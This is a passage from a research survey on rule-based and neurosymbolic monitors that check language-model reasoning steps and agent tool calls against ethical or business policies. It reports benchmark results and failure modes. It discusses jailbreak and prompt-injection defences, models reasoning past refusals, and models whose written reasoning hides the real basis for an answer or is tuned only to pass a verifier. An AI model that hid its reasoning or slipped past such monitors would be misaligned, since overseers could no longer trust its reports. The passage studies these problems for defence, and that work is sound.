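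These success rates measure how often a proof was found for a conclusion that the researchers had supplied, and the model could add premises for up to three rounds until the proof succeeded. In Farjami and colleagues' KD version of the feverish patient case, the model added that treatment becomes a duty once saving his life matters most and his refusal no longer counts against it. This premise contains nearly the whole moral judgment. Many doctors would agree with it, though some would first ask whether the patient had left instructions while he was well. The prover cannot detect that the premise leaves this question out. With a gate like CPUNeSy's, the model would have to cite a source for the premise, such as the clinic's written code, so a person could at least see where the judgment came from.

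A solver is better suited to the smaller job of checking whether a moral dilemma is a real conflict. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) collected dilemmas from classic novels and used Z3 to check whether a person could fulfill either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. They then trained a small model to write arguments that it judged to be better, without using a solver in the judging. On a separate set of difficult moral choices, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 percent of cases before training and 6.6 percent after. But its accuracy at picking the right moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. Its judgments became more consistent but not better, much as Logic-Explainer's explanations became far more valid but only a little more accurate.

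### Valid and harmful

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. That definition leaves out who will read the conclusion and what they will do with it. Suppose an employer writes to the clinic to ask whether a patient has any long-term illness, and the assistant reasons as follows:

1. The patient takes a certain drug.
2. Doctors prescribe this drug only to people who have HIV.
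3. So the patient has HIV.
4. HIV is a long-term illness.
5. So the answer to the employer's question is yes, the patient has HIV.

A check like VeriCoT's should pass all five sentences. The first comes from the record, the second and fourth come from a medical reference, and the third and fifth follow from earlier sentences. The reasoning has no mistakes, and the patient may lose his job because its conclusion is true.

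To catch this, the clinic would need an ethical rule on top of the logical test, perhaps that the assistant must not work out a diagnosis for any purpose other than the patient's care:

statesDiagnosis(step, patient), ¬forCareOf(step, patient) ⇒ F(step)

A program might settle the first condition by examining the sentence, but this is harder than it seems. Sentence 1 doesn't name the illness, but a pharmacist would recognize it from the description. To settle the second condition, the program would also need to know who asked, who will read the answer, and whether the patient agreed. In a summary for the patient's own doctor, sentence 3 helps her avoid drugs that react badly with his treatment, so a rule that banned the inference outright would put him at risk.

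The rule also needs exceptions, for example for emergencies, and a ranking to settle conflicts with other duties. VeriCoT's formulas have neither, while the ranked reasons that Jahn and colleagues use in GRACE allow for both. An ethical check on reasoning would therefore need many of the methods described in the previous section, as well as a good translation of the norm, which is a separate problem.

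Another reasonable option is to allow the inference and block the message. This patient is harmed when the employer reads the answer, and the clinic's rule on outside recipients already covers that. Checking the reasoning adds more when no later action would reveal the harm, as when a doctor acts on the assistant's unsupported remark that a patient is too confused to decide for himself.

### Scoring each thought with a neural network

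If a moral rule is hard to write out, a developer can train a network to recognize harmful reasoning from examples. The checks in this group are neural or combine neural networks with rules, so they don't offer the guarantees of a purely rule-based check.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,018 chains of reasoning in which four open models fully or partly complied with harmful requests. Each of the 56,931 sentences in these chains has one of 16 labels for its role, such as talking oneself out of a refusal, assuming that the user means well, or noting a risk. People labeled 691 sentences, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used as examples to label the full set.

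Detectors could usually distinguish harmful sentences from safe ones. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activations scored above 0.85 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With all 16 labels, these classifiers scored about 0.5, the best general-purpose language model scored 0.56, and a small model that Kakkar and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.64.

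Some labels depend on what the model writes next. The sentence "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as an honest warning if the model goes on to refuse, and as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help. The labelers saw the whole chain, but a monitor that has to decide before the next sentence is written can't make this distinction, even with better training. The monitor may also have no early sign to act on. In about 70 percent of the chains that reached harmful content, none of the five sentences before that content voiced a concern or made an excuse.

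Kakkar and colleagues also argue that a safer-looking answer can hide worse reasoning, but their evidence is thin. They found seven requests on which two models' responses received different safety ratings. In two of these, the better-rated response had the larger share of harmful steps, in one case 62.5 percent against 41.7 percent. Even the better-rated responses were partly harmful, because the collection includes only responses that are at least partly harmful. The two cases show that the pattern can occur, but not that it is common.

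Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, use scores to intervene while the model is reasoning. Their system gives each thought three safety scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

S = 0.3 · lexical + 0.5 · semantic + 0.2 · policy

The lexical score comes from a rule-based list of sensitive words and patterns. A small neural network gives the semantic score. The policy score is meant to detect attempts to get around the rules over several steps. The system cuts off a thought if its total score is low. If the total is borderline, the system rewords the thought several times and scores each version. Widely varying scores suggest that the original wording obscured a problem, so the system rewrites the thought.

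Pan and colleagues tested SFCoT on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 195 prompts designed to break its safeguards. Without protection, 59 percent of the attacks succeeded. A filter on the final answer reduced this to 45 percent, and SFCoT reduced it to 12 percent. This is the best evidence so far that checking individual reasoning steps can stop harmful output that a final filter misses, although it comes from one small model and a small sample. SFCoT also made the model worse at harmless work, lowering its score on grade-school math problems from 90 to 83 percent.

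Rules also work very differently in the formula than in the Pac-Man supervisor. A thought that fails the policy test completely but does perfectly on the other two still scores 0.8, and whether it passes depends on the threshold the developers set. The Pac-Man supervisor removes any move that violates even one undefeated prohibition, as long as a compliant move is available.

### Reasoning that is not on the page

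All of these checks, except the classifiers that read activations, work on text. They can help only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and there are reasons to doubt that it always does. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *NSF-CoT*. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) states the strongest form of this view in its title.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) reports that models that reasoned in writing often failed to answer "uncertain" when that was the correct answer to a logic problem. The paper suggests that they were reproducing the most common answers in their training data, "true" and "false", and that the written logic did not determine their answers. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A more direct test is to delete or corrupt part of the written reasoning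 and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably did not need that part.

As Pramanik and colleagues point out, such a test does not show whether the steps support the answer. VeriCoT checks that support, but not whether the steps influenced the answer. Suppose the clinic's assistant advises against an expensive operation because the patient is 84, but writes only about side effects. Even if every sentence is true and every inference is valid, a rule against age discrimination would not detect the problem, because the written steps never mention age.

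Rewarding a model for passing the check might make this worse. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to prefer reasoning that VeriCoT accepts. On biomedical questions, its pass rate rose from 22.9 to 26.8 percent, but its accuracy did not improve, going from 79.7 to 79.4 percent. There is no sign that the model was hiding anything, but the same training would also reward a model that had something to leave out for writing reasoning that passes.

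CPUNeSy avoids part of the problem because a program, rather than the language model, computes the answer from the premises that the gate has admitted. The recorded derivation is therefore the one that produced the answer. But the language model still proposes the premises. For the 84-year-old patient, it could submit five well-sourced facts about side effects and none about the years of life he might gain.

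## How far do step checks reduce violations in language-model agents?

A monitor for tool calls has an advantage over a check on written reasoning because it examines the same call that the software will execute. In several tests from 2026, such monitors stopped most of the calls that broke the monitors' rules. In one test, the share of an agent's database changes that broke a rule fell from 66 percent to under 3 percent. But most of the rules were business policies, such as those on cancellations and baggage, so the tests are weaker evidence about ethical constraints.

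Much of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent receives a written policy and tools that read or change a database. Many of the airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, including those the policy forbids. At the end of the conversation, the benchmark mainly checks whether the database is in the correct state.

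### Why blocking can help an agent succeed

*Reason Less, Verify More* tried four short hand-written checks on the airline tasks. They stop cancellations that the policy does not allow, changes to the number of passengers, wrong baggage charges, and changes to records that the agent has not read.

In one task, a customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent accepts the false time and proposes the cancellation. Before the tool runs, the gate looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already taken. Because the reservation doesn't qualify, the gate blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. Agents solved this task in 16 of 16 runs with the gate and in at most 1 of 16 without it. Reminding the agent of the rule would not have helped, because the agent had the facts wrong.

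Across all 50 airline tasks, the gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The gates helped because 78 percent of the agent's failures produced no error message. In these cases, the tool made a forbidden change that left the final database wrong, and the agent received no signal to correct it. Blocking the change keeps the database intact and lets the agent try again. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 14 to 33 percent. The smaller rise on the other tasks could be due to chance. Some of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives with each block, which the experiment did not test separately.

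The four gates varied in accuracy. In an audit, all 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used stronger agents and several dozen rules for each business. Their monitor, FORGE, states rules in Datalog, a logical language for deriving new facts from a database. Suppose an agent tries to book a flight with one checked bag, although the customer never mentioned luggage. In simplified form, the relevant rule is:

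Deny(a) :- books_flight(a), bags(a) > 0, not UserRequestedBags

The sign ":-" means "if". FORGE takes the number of bags from the proposed call and searches the customer's messages for a request. It finds none, so it derives Deny and blocks the booking. The agent can then book the flight without the bag. FORGE blocked 93 airline calls, 22 of them because of unrequested bags.

Average success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, with larger gains for agents that tried to break rules more often. FORGE blocked at least one call on 19 of the 50 tasks for GPT-5.2, whose success rose by 14.5 points. It did so on 12 tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, whose success rose by 7.5 points, and on only two for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose success fell by 1.5 points.

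In the shop, average success rose only from 86.3 to 87.4 percent. *Reason Less, Verify More* found no gain on a small set of retail tasks and attributed this to the shop's tools, which already reject many forbidden calls.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a team of agents that research the side effects of medicines. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before it looked up drug labels in a US government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, because each blocked agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

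### Violations that the final result hides

Task success is a poor measure of whether an agent follows the rules. *NOMOS* counts violations directly. In this system, a language model turns the written policy into candidate rules, and a program repairs or discards any that could not work. Ten rules remained for the airline and five for the shop. The main agent was Gemma-4-26B, an open model.

The rule behind most of the refusals was that the agent must have the customer's explicit confirmation before it changes anything. Suppose the agent announces two changes and the customer says yes once:

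1. The agent proposes the first change. The gate finds the customer's yes and allows the call.
2. The gate marks that confirmation as used.
3. The agent proposes the second change. The gate finds no unused confirmation, so it blocks the call and returns the rule.
4. The agent asks again, and the customer's second yes lets the call through.

As with Sankar and colleagues' monitor, the agent's own claims don't count. The gate accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages.

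With the gate, the share of database changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. The developers counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, not the gate's own. The size of the drop depends partly on what a yes covers. If one yes is enough for all the changes the agent has announced, the airline rate falls from 36.8 to 2.6 percent and the shop's from 13.6 to 5.3 percent. Both sets of rates cover only the clauses included in the hand-written rules, so the true rates for the whole policy could be higher.

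The airline agent also made far fewer changes with the gate, 116 compared with 353 without it. Its success rate still rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent, although a rise of that size in single runs could be chance. One reason for the rise is that the agent should refuse many airline requests. A second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, made only 28 changes in 250 conversations with the gate but succeeded in 117 of them, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change. An agent can do quite well on these tasks without changing the database, whereas the clinic's assistant would be useless if it never sent anything.

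In the shop, the agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it (582 against 611), so inactivity does not explain the drop in violations. The success rate fell only slightly, from 52.4 to 50.2 percent. Among successful conversations, 52 of 239 contained a violation without the gate, compared with 11 of 229 with it. A missing confirmation usually does not change the final database, so the benchmark gives full credit to an agent that never asked for confirmation. Palumbo and colleagues found something similar when they ran the shop's agents without FORGE. In 17 conversations, an agent broke policy by looking up products before checking who the customer was, and 13 of these conversations received full marks.

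### A violation made of ordinary calls

Agents sometimes break a rule by leaving out a step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documentation often contains rules, such as a requirement to validate an intermediate file before using it.

Their main example is an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent has to find moving objects, so it first estimates how the camera itself moved. It saves this estimate, called M, and then uses M to line up the video frames without validating it. In simplified form, the rule is:

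use(x) at step n ⇒ validate(x) at some step before n

VIGIL records each tool call's action, arguments and result. When the agent proposes to use M, VIGIL gives the solver Z3 the rule and the record so far. The record contains no validation of M, so Z3 finds that the facts contradict the rule and identifies the proposed step as the one to block. In the recorded run, the agent checked the format of its final output, and it passed. The output could still have been wrong about which objects were moving, and the car might have treated a pedestrian as part of the background.

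This check depends on memory of earlier steps, as do many of FORGE's rules. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. It caught 69 of the 72 (95.8 percent recall) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs, so 69 of its 77 alarms were correct (89.6 percent precision). AgentSpec, which evaluates a rule only when a particular action comes up, caught 34 of the 72. Claude Opus 4.6, judging each run as a whole, caught 48.

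The test used completed runs, so it measures detection and cannot show whether the agents would have recovered from a block. The precision also depends on how common violations are. Nearly half of these runs broke a rule, but if only one in twenty did, the same error rates would make about two of every three alarms false. Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alarms in a separate test on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as Nvidia and Databricks.

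### Why one study found no effect

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, reported that step checks, called gates, made no significant difference on tau2-bench. Im ran 540 conversations without gates and 540 with three gates, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as the agents. The gates checked each change the agent proposed, asked the agent to correct any change that failed, and ended the conversation if the correction failed. A violation meant that the agent changed the database in a task where it should have changed nothing. In Im's paired counts, violations occurred in 58 of 300 airline conversations without gates and 51 of 300 with them, and in 2 of 240 retail conversations without gates and 3 of 240 with them.

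The most important difference is probably that Im's gates used a language model instead of symbolic rules. GPT-4.1-mini judged each proposed change from a record of the conversation that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, a customer asked for a change that the policy allowed because the order was still pending. The word "pending" came at about character 950 of a tool's output, so the model never received it. The model rejected the change five times for lack of evidence, and the gates ended the conversation.

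The gates also ended only 15 conversations, while the gate in *NOMOS* refused 226 calls in 250 airline conversations. A language model can do better as a verifier if it has the evidence. When *NOMOS* replaced its gate with a model that read the whole dialogue, task success did not change significantly. But when the verifier was a locally run model, the agent solved only 16 percent of tasks in all five attempts, half as many as with the gate.

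The retail result is explained by the low base rate, since two violations in 240 conversations left almost nothing to prevent. About one airline conversation in five had a violation, so the base rate does not explain that result. A modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed in a sample of that size, but a reduction as large as the one in *NOMOS* would have been noticeable, because it would have left only a few of the 58 violations.

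The measured reduction also depends on what counts as a violation. Im did not count a missing confirmation if the customer wanted the change and was entitled to it. A gate could therefore have prevented every such lapse without changing Im's figures, even though confirmation was the most common reason for refusals in *NOMOS*.

Im did not rerun the experiment with repaired gates, so nobody knows how much of the result the missing evidence explains. The study is weak evidence against rule-based checks, but better evidence that a check can't work without the facts it needs.

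The main results are:

| Test | Kind of rule | Violations, without → with check | Tasks completed, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hand-written gates, airline | Business policy | Not measured | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| FORGE, airline | Business policy | No overall rate; 93 calls blocked in 600 runs | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| FORGE, shop | Business policy, with identity checks | No overall rate; 153 calls blocked in 1,368 runs | 86.3% → 87.4% |
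| FORGE, drug research | Access permission | 40 → 0 lookups in 15 runs | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 |
| NOMOS, airline | Business policy | 66.3% → 2.6% of database changes | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS, shop | Business policy, with identity checks | 30.8% → 6.9% of database changes | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| VIGIL, recorded runs | Rules in skill documentation, some about safety | Detected 69 of 72; flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs | Not measured |
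| Im's gates, airline | Business policy, judged by a language model | 58 → 51 of 300 conversations | No significant change |
| Im's gates, shop | Business policy, judged by a language model | 2 → 3 of 240 conversations | No significant change |

For Im's gates, the last column shows whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise.

### From refunds to ethics

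Most of the rules in the table are business policies. An airline wrongs nobody by letting a customer change a cheap ticket, for example. A few rules are closer to ethical ones. Asking before changing someone's booking is a simple way to get consent, and an identity check protects the customer's privacy.

The results should carry over best to ethical norms that a program can decide from recorded facts. The clinic's consent rule is a good candidate, because the patient's consent is either on file or not. So is the rule on outside recipients. In a banking test, *NOMOS* enforced a comparable rule that allowed payments only to people whom the customer had named or who already appeared in the payment history. Attackers hid instructions in the material that the agent read. Without the gate, 46.5 percent of these attacks succeeded, and with it, none of the 288 did. In eight of the 288, however, the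 customer still lost money to a payment they had not asked for, which the rule allowed because the recipient was in the payment history.

*Reason Less, Verify More* limits its claims to rules that a program can decide from the database and the proposed call. It leaves out rules that need legal interpretation or human judgment, and many ethical norms need both. A rule against humiliating a patient, for example, doesn't correspond to any database field.

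FORGE can handle vaguer rules by using a language model to check them. Palumbo and colleagues describe a user called Alex, who has separate agents for private life and for dealing with a manager. The manager asks whether Alex is free that week. The private agent drafts a reply that mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with Alex's parents and stress about a failed pitch to a client. A privacy rule forbids giving reasons for being busy, so FORGE has the model check the reply for such reasons. The model finds several, and FORGE blocks the reply. The private agent then rewrites it to give only the times when Alex is free or busy.

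This is the most clearly ethical rule in any of these tests, and it has the weakest guarantee. If the language model overlooks a cleverly worded reference to the doctor, FORGE will deliver it. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate the exchange but don't report how often the model makes such mistakes. Another of their privacy rules lets an agent share project data with a client only after a vice president approves. FORGE can enforce that rule without a language model because the approval is a recorded event.

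Ethical norms also conflict more often. In FORGE, a denial always beats a permission. If the clinic wrote its rule on outside recipients as a plain denial, a separate rule allowing emergency messages would have no effect, and the ambulance crew would get nothing. The clinic would have to write the exception into the prohibition:

Deny(a) :- SendsRecord(a), OutsideRecipient(a), not Emergency(a)

Writing exceptions into the rules works when there is only one exception, but becomes hard when a dozen duties can override one another. Defeasible deontic logic addresses this problem by ranking the rules. None of these tests measured how well a monitor resolves such conflicts.

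Measuring whether an ethical check works would also be harder. In Im's study, two people judged whether agents had complied with the airline's and the shop's written policies. They agreed on 65 percent of 120 conversations, and on 74 percent after meeting to settle their criteria. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Judges would probably differ more over whether an agent had respected a patient's dignity, so a reported drop in violations would depend heavily on who the judges were.

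The gain in task success is the finding least likely to carry over to ethical constraints. On the airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation also counts as a failed task, because the benchmark's designers based the correct outcomes on the policy. Ethics often requires an agent to give up something that its task rewards, as the Pac-Man agent gave up points by leaving the ghosts alone. Similarly, an assistant asked to answer an employer's question about a patient fails its task when a privacy rule correctly blocks the answer.

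## Where do the rules break?

The airline and shop monitors had short rules and could look up most of the facts they needed in a database. An ethical monitor would often have neither advantage. Even if its logic is correct, it can reach a wrong verdict because someone translated a rule badly, a program labeled the situation wrongly, nobody anticipated the case, or two duties conflict.

### Errors in translation

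The clinic's consent rule forbids the assistant to open a record unless the patient has consented to that use. A language model might put this into logic as follows:

¬consented(patient) ⇒ F(open(record))

The words "to that use" have disappeared. A patient who agreed only to the use of his record for his own care now counts as having agreed to everything, so the assistant could search his record for signs that he might buy a weight-loss course. The correct version keeps track of the use:

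¬consented(patient, use) ⇒ F(open(record, use))

Both formulas are well formed, so a theorem prover will work with either.

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, tested how well models handle such translations. Their 6,232 tasks cover US taxes, immigration appeals and housing law, where the rules are legal, and airline baggage fees, where they are business policy. None of the tasks is about ethics. A model receives the rules and the facts of a case and translates both into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A solver then runs the program to get the answer. For comparison, the models also answered directly, without writing a program. The table gives the best scores among eight general-purpose models from 2025 on tasks chosen for their difficulty:

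| Task | Best score with translation | Best score answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating tax | 44.4% right (o3) | 41.2% right (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Calculating baggage fees | 90.8% right (o3) | 37.8% right (o3) |
| Judging claims about tax | F1 of 52.7 (Kimi K2) | F1 of 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Immigration appeals | F1 of 65.9 (GPT-5.1) | F1 of 71.5 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law | F1 of 46.8 (GPT-5.1) | F1 of 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

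F1 here runs from 0 to 100, and random guessing would score around 50. Each sample has only 28 to 80 tasks, so o3's true accuracy on the tax calculations could be anywhere from about 29 to 60 percent. Newer models would probably do better.

Translation clearly helped with baggage fees, but only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, o3 got 18.5 percent right. Many of the wrong answers came from programs that ran normally, so the solver gave no warning.

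Dou and colleagues also examined the tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In more than nine out of ten of the housing law failures, the program had applied the wrong rule. Part of the difficulty may be finding the right passage in a long law. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) gave models the law as a searchable file. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the tax calculations rose from 30 to 60 percent, but that of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, fell from 34 to 11 percent. The models answered directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether searching also improves translation into logic.

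*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five older models could judge if one statement about duties or permissions follows from another. GPT-4o answered 84.2 percent of 640 problems correctly without examples and 97.0 percent with them. It often failed to infer "you may" from "you must", but some of these failures are sensible readings of English. For example, it answered that "You must take care of your health" does not imply "You can choose to take care of your health", and many people would agree.

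More worryingly, GPT-4o did worse on statements that contradicted common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Without examples, its accuracy was 94 percent on statements that fit common sense and 72 percent on those that contradicted it. A clinic with an unusual policy should therefore check the policy's translation with extra care.

*Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) found that models rely heavily on words like "must" and "should" when judging obligations. GPT-4o classified 2 percent of everyday sentences as obligations, and 98 percent after the researchers added such words. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest increase, from 0 to 54 percent. The words influenced people too, but less. On a scale of obligation from 0 to 5, they raised people's average rating of the sentences from 1.9 to 3.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

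Missing a real duty may be worse for a clinic than inventing one. GPT-4o recognized only 6 percent of sentences about real duties as obligations when they lacked words such as "should". It could treat "staff should offer visitors tea" as a duty and miss "we tell relatives about a death in person".

A clinic, however, has to translate its rules only once, whereas the models in DeonticBench had to translate the law again for every case. The clinic could have a person check its three formulas and then reuse them. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) splits a law into short provisions and has language models translate each one separately, a method that would suit such a review.

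Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) add automatic checks in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*. A language model drafts the rules, and a program tests each draft for correct syntax, contradictions with existing rules, and compliance with safety requirements. They have tried the system on two driving scenarios. The faulty consent rule is well formed and contradicts no existing rule, so it would pass the first two tests. A simple test case would expose it, such as a marketing department asking for the record of a patient who agreed to its use only for his own care.

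### Grounding errors

A well-translated rule can still give the wrong result if the facts are wrong. Suppose the ambulance service asks for a patient's list of medicines to finish the paperwork for a journey last month. A note in the patient's file from the day of the journey says "collapsed, condition life-threatening", and a neural classifier reads it and labels the patient's life as being in danger now. The emergency rule then applies and outranks the rule on outsiders, so the prover concludes that sending the list is obligatory. Every inference is valid, but the patient is at home and feeling fine. With the correct label, the prover would have forbidden the message. A missing label can also do harm. If a patient collapses and nobody records it, the emergency rule doesn't apply, and the monitor blocks the message to the ambulance crew.

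In DeonticBench's tax calculations, models often apply the right rule but get the facts wrong, such as a taxpayer's filing status. This accounted for 52 percent of the errors on the tasks that all three models kept failing when they had no examples.

Li and colleagues found lower error rates in tests of CPUNeSy. On two sets of questions, grounding failed for 20 of 1,283 items and 34 of 1,853, less than 2 percent in each case. But a verdict may depend on many labels. If a verdict needed ten, each with an independent 1.8 percent chance of being wrong, about one verdict in six would rest on at least one wrong label. Even with no grounding errors, the system gave 15 wrong verdicts out of 301 on one set, though none out of 457 on the other.

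A network can also reach correct verdicts from wrong labels, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls a reasoning shortcut. This can happen when developers train the network on final answers without checking the intermediate labels. Suppose the clinic forbids a message if the recipient is an outsider or if the patient hasn't consented, and trains a network on past verdicts. The network might swap the two labels, marking the recipient as an outsider when consent is missing, and consent as missing when the recipient is an outsider. Every verdict is still correct, because either label blocks the message. But if the clinic later drops the rule on outsiders and keeps the rule on consent, the monitor will block messages to outsiders even when the patient has consented, and allow messages to insiders when the patient hasn't.

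The clinic would have to test the labels themselves to catch this. It can avoid some of the problem by taking facts from a database, as Sankar and colleagues do, and by using narrow labels. "The patient is unconscious at 14:05" is easier to verify than "the patient's life is in danger", and a rule can derive the second from the first. Li and colleagues' results suggest that narrow labels may help. Their system gave no wrong answers out of 233 when it accepted only basic facts from the language model. When it also accepted broader statements, it got 9 of 235 answers wrong on one set of questions and 11 of 192 on the other. The restriction also changed what the model proposed, which may explain some of the difference.

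### Cases nobody thought of

In the therapy example from Jahn and colleagues, the system fails even though every label is correct and its rules are ethical in the full sense. When the patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself, the assistant does nothing because the privacy rule keeps it from revealing his location. The guard allows this because doing nothing reveals no private data.

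After the human adviser objects, the system detects that the permitted types of action never included reporting the danger, so it has to change the rules rather than the guard. It adds a duty to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above every rule that applied in the case.

But only the privacy rule had applied. When the patient's next message includes "please do not intervene", a rule to follow his explicit wishes applies as well. Nobody has ranked that rule against the new duty, so the neural part has to choose between them. The correction solved the case that led to it but not a close variant. The new duty may also be too broad. If a patient mentions that he plans to get very drunk at a wedding, that harm is foreseeable too, so the system could send an ambulance.

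In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules have an "open texture", meaning that their words have a core of clear cases and an edge where their application is uncertain. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. According to Hart, lawmakers can't remove this uncertainty by writing more carefully, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in situations they have never considered. When such a case comes up, a judge has to choose between the interests at stake.

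A monitor normally has no judge to decide borderline cases. Its logic classifies roller skates as either a vehicle or not a vehicle, so it returns a result without anyone noticing that the classification was a choice. The same could happen in a clinic with a nurse's handwritten note, which may or may not count as part of a patient's record.

Some monitors can refer uncertain cases to a person, which would help with the nurse's note but not with the patient on his way to the park. His location was clearly private, so the monitor would not have marked the case as uncertain. Whoever wrote the rule hadn't decided how much privacy matters when a life is at stake.

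### Conflicting duties

Logicians test their systems on deontic paradoxes, which are short stories in which a logic of obligation gives absurd results. In one of them, Plato's dilemma, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but your child has an emergency and needs your help. Most people would say that you should help the child. Standard deontic logic, the logic called KD in Farjami and colleagues' experiments, can't reach this answer:

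1. You ought to meet your friend: O(meet).
2. You ought to help your child: O(help).
3. If you help your child, you can't meet your friend, so you ought not to meet your friend: O(¬meet).
4. In this logic, O(meet) implies that O(¬meet) is false, so there is a contradiction.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so the logic now makes every act obligatory, including robbing a bank.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, solve the dilemma with answer-set programming. In this kind of logic programming, a solver generates the combinations of statements that satisfy all the strict rules and then picks the best of them. A weak constraint is a rule that the solver may break at a cost. Each has a weight and a level, and the solver first minimizes the cost at the highest level, then at the next one down. In simplified form, the dilemma looks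 like this:

:∼ -O(help), Happens(emergency). [1:3]

:∼ -O(meet). [1:2]

:- Do(help), Do(meet).

The sign ":∼" marks a weak constraint. The first line adds a cost of 1 at level 3 if there is an emergency and helping is not obligatory. The second adds a cost of 1 at level 2 if meeting the friend is not obligatory. The last line is a strict rule that you can't do both. Elsewhere in the program, a strict rule requires you to do whatever is obligatory, and each obligation costs 1 at level 1 to keep the solver from adding needless ones. The solver compares these combinations:

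| What is obligatory | Cost at level 3 | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the child | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meeting the friend | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Helping the child is the preferred option because it is the only one with no penalty at level 3. The clinic could resolve its conflict the same way, by putting the duty to inform an ambulance crew at level 3 and the ban on outside recipients at level 2.

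With weights, a designer can also make several smaller duties together matter as much as a large one. The Pac-Man supervisor's score can't do this because it only counts rules. In 1,000 games of the vegan version, Hatschka and colleagues' agent ate about 31 ghosts, compared with about 43 for the original supervisor. That difference could be due to chance, but their program also took about a third less time.

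The winning combination contains no duty to meet the friend. Anyone who thinks you still owe the friend an apology would have to add a rule for it, and such rules are easy to get wrong. Hatschka and colleagues discuss a rule that a cottage must not have a fence and a second rule that any fence it does have must be white. Writing the second rule as an exception to the first accidentally permits white fences. The same mistake could turn the clinic's duty to tell a patient when his record has gone to the wrong person into permission to send records to anyone, as long as the patient is told.

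The solver also can't determine which duty is more important, so people have to assign the levels and weights. This method makes every duty comparable with every other, whereas Jahn and colleagues' approach can leave two duties unranked, which may be more honest when people disagree.

### What the remedies can fix

Defeasible rules and weak constraints work well for exceptions and conflicts that somebody has thought of. They don't help with mistranslated rules or wrong labels, and they become hard to maintain as rules are added. A dozen duties form 66 pairs, and each pair might need a ranking. Rehan and colleagues point out that even a minor change to a large set of rules can force revisions to many other rules in it.

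Case-based correction can add exceptions that nobody thought of, but only after a mistake. A clinic could make some of these corrections earlier by running the assistant on invented messages and having doctors object to its mistakes. The resulting rules would be only as good as the doctors' objections and might still fail on slightly different cases, as the new duty to report harm did.

Human review is probably the best protection against translation errors before the system goes into use, when reviewers can take their time. It is less reliable during a run. A nurse who read the request from the ambulance service would soon notice that the note about the collapse was a month old, but nothing would prompt the monitor to send her the request, since it already had a label and a valid proof. The patient on his way to the park also may not have time to wait for a reviewer.

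Another approach is to give the model reasons instead of a list of rules, as Anthropic does in the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. This training shapes a neural model but adds no symbolic check, so it can't guarantee anything about a particular step. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they generally prefer good judgment, because situations often arise that the rules weren't written for, and the rules can then defeat their own purpose.

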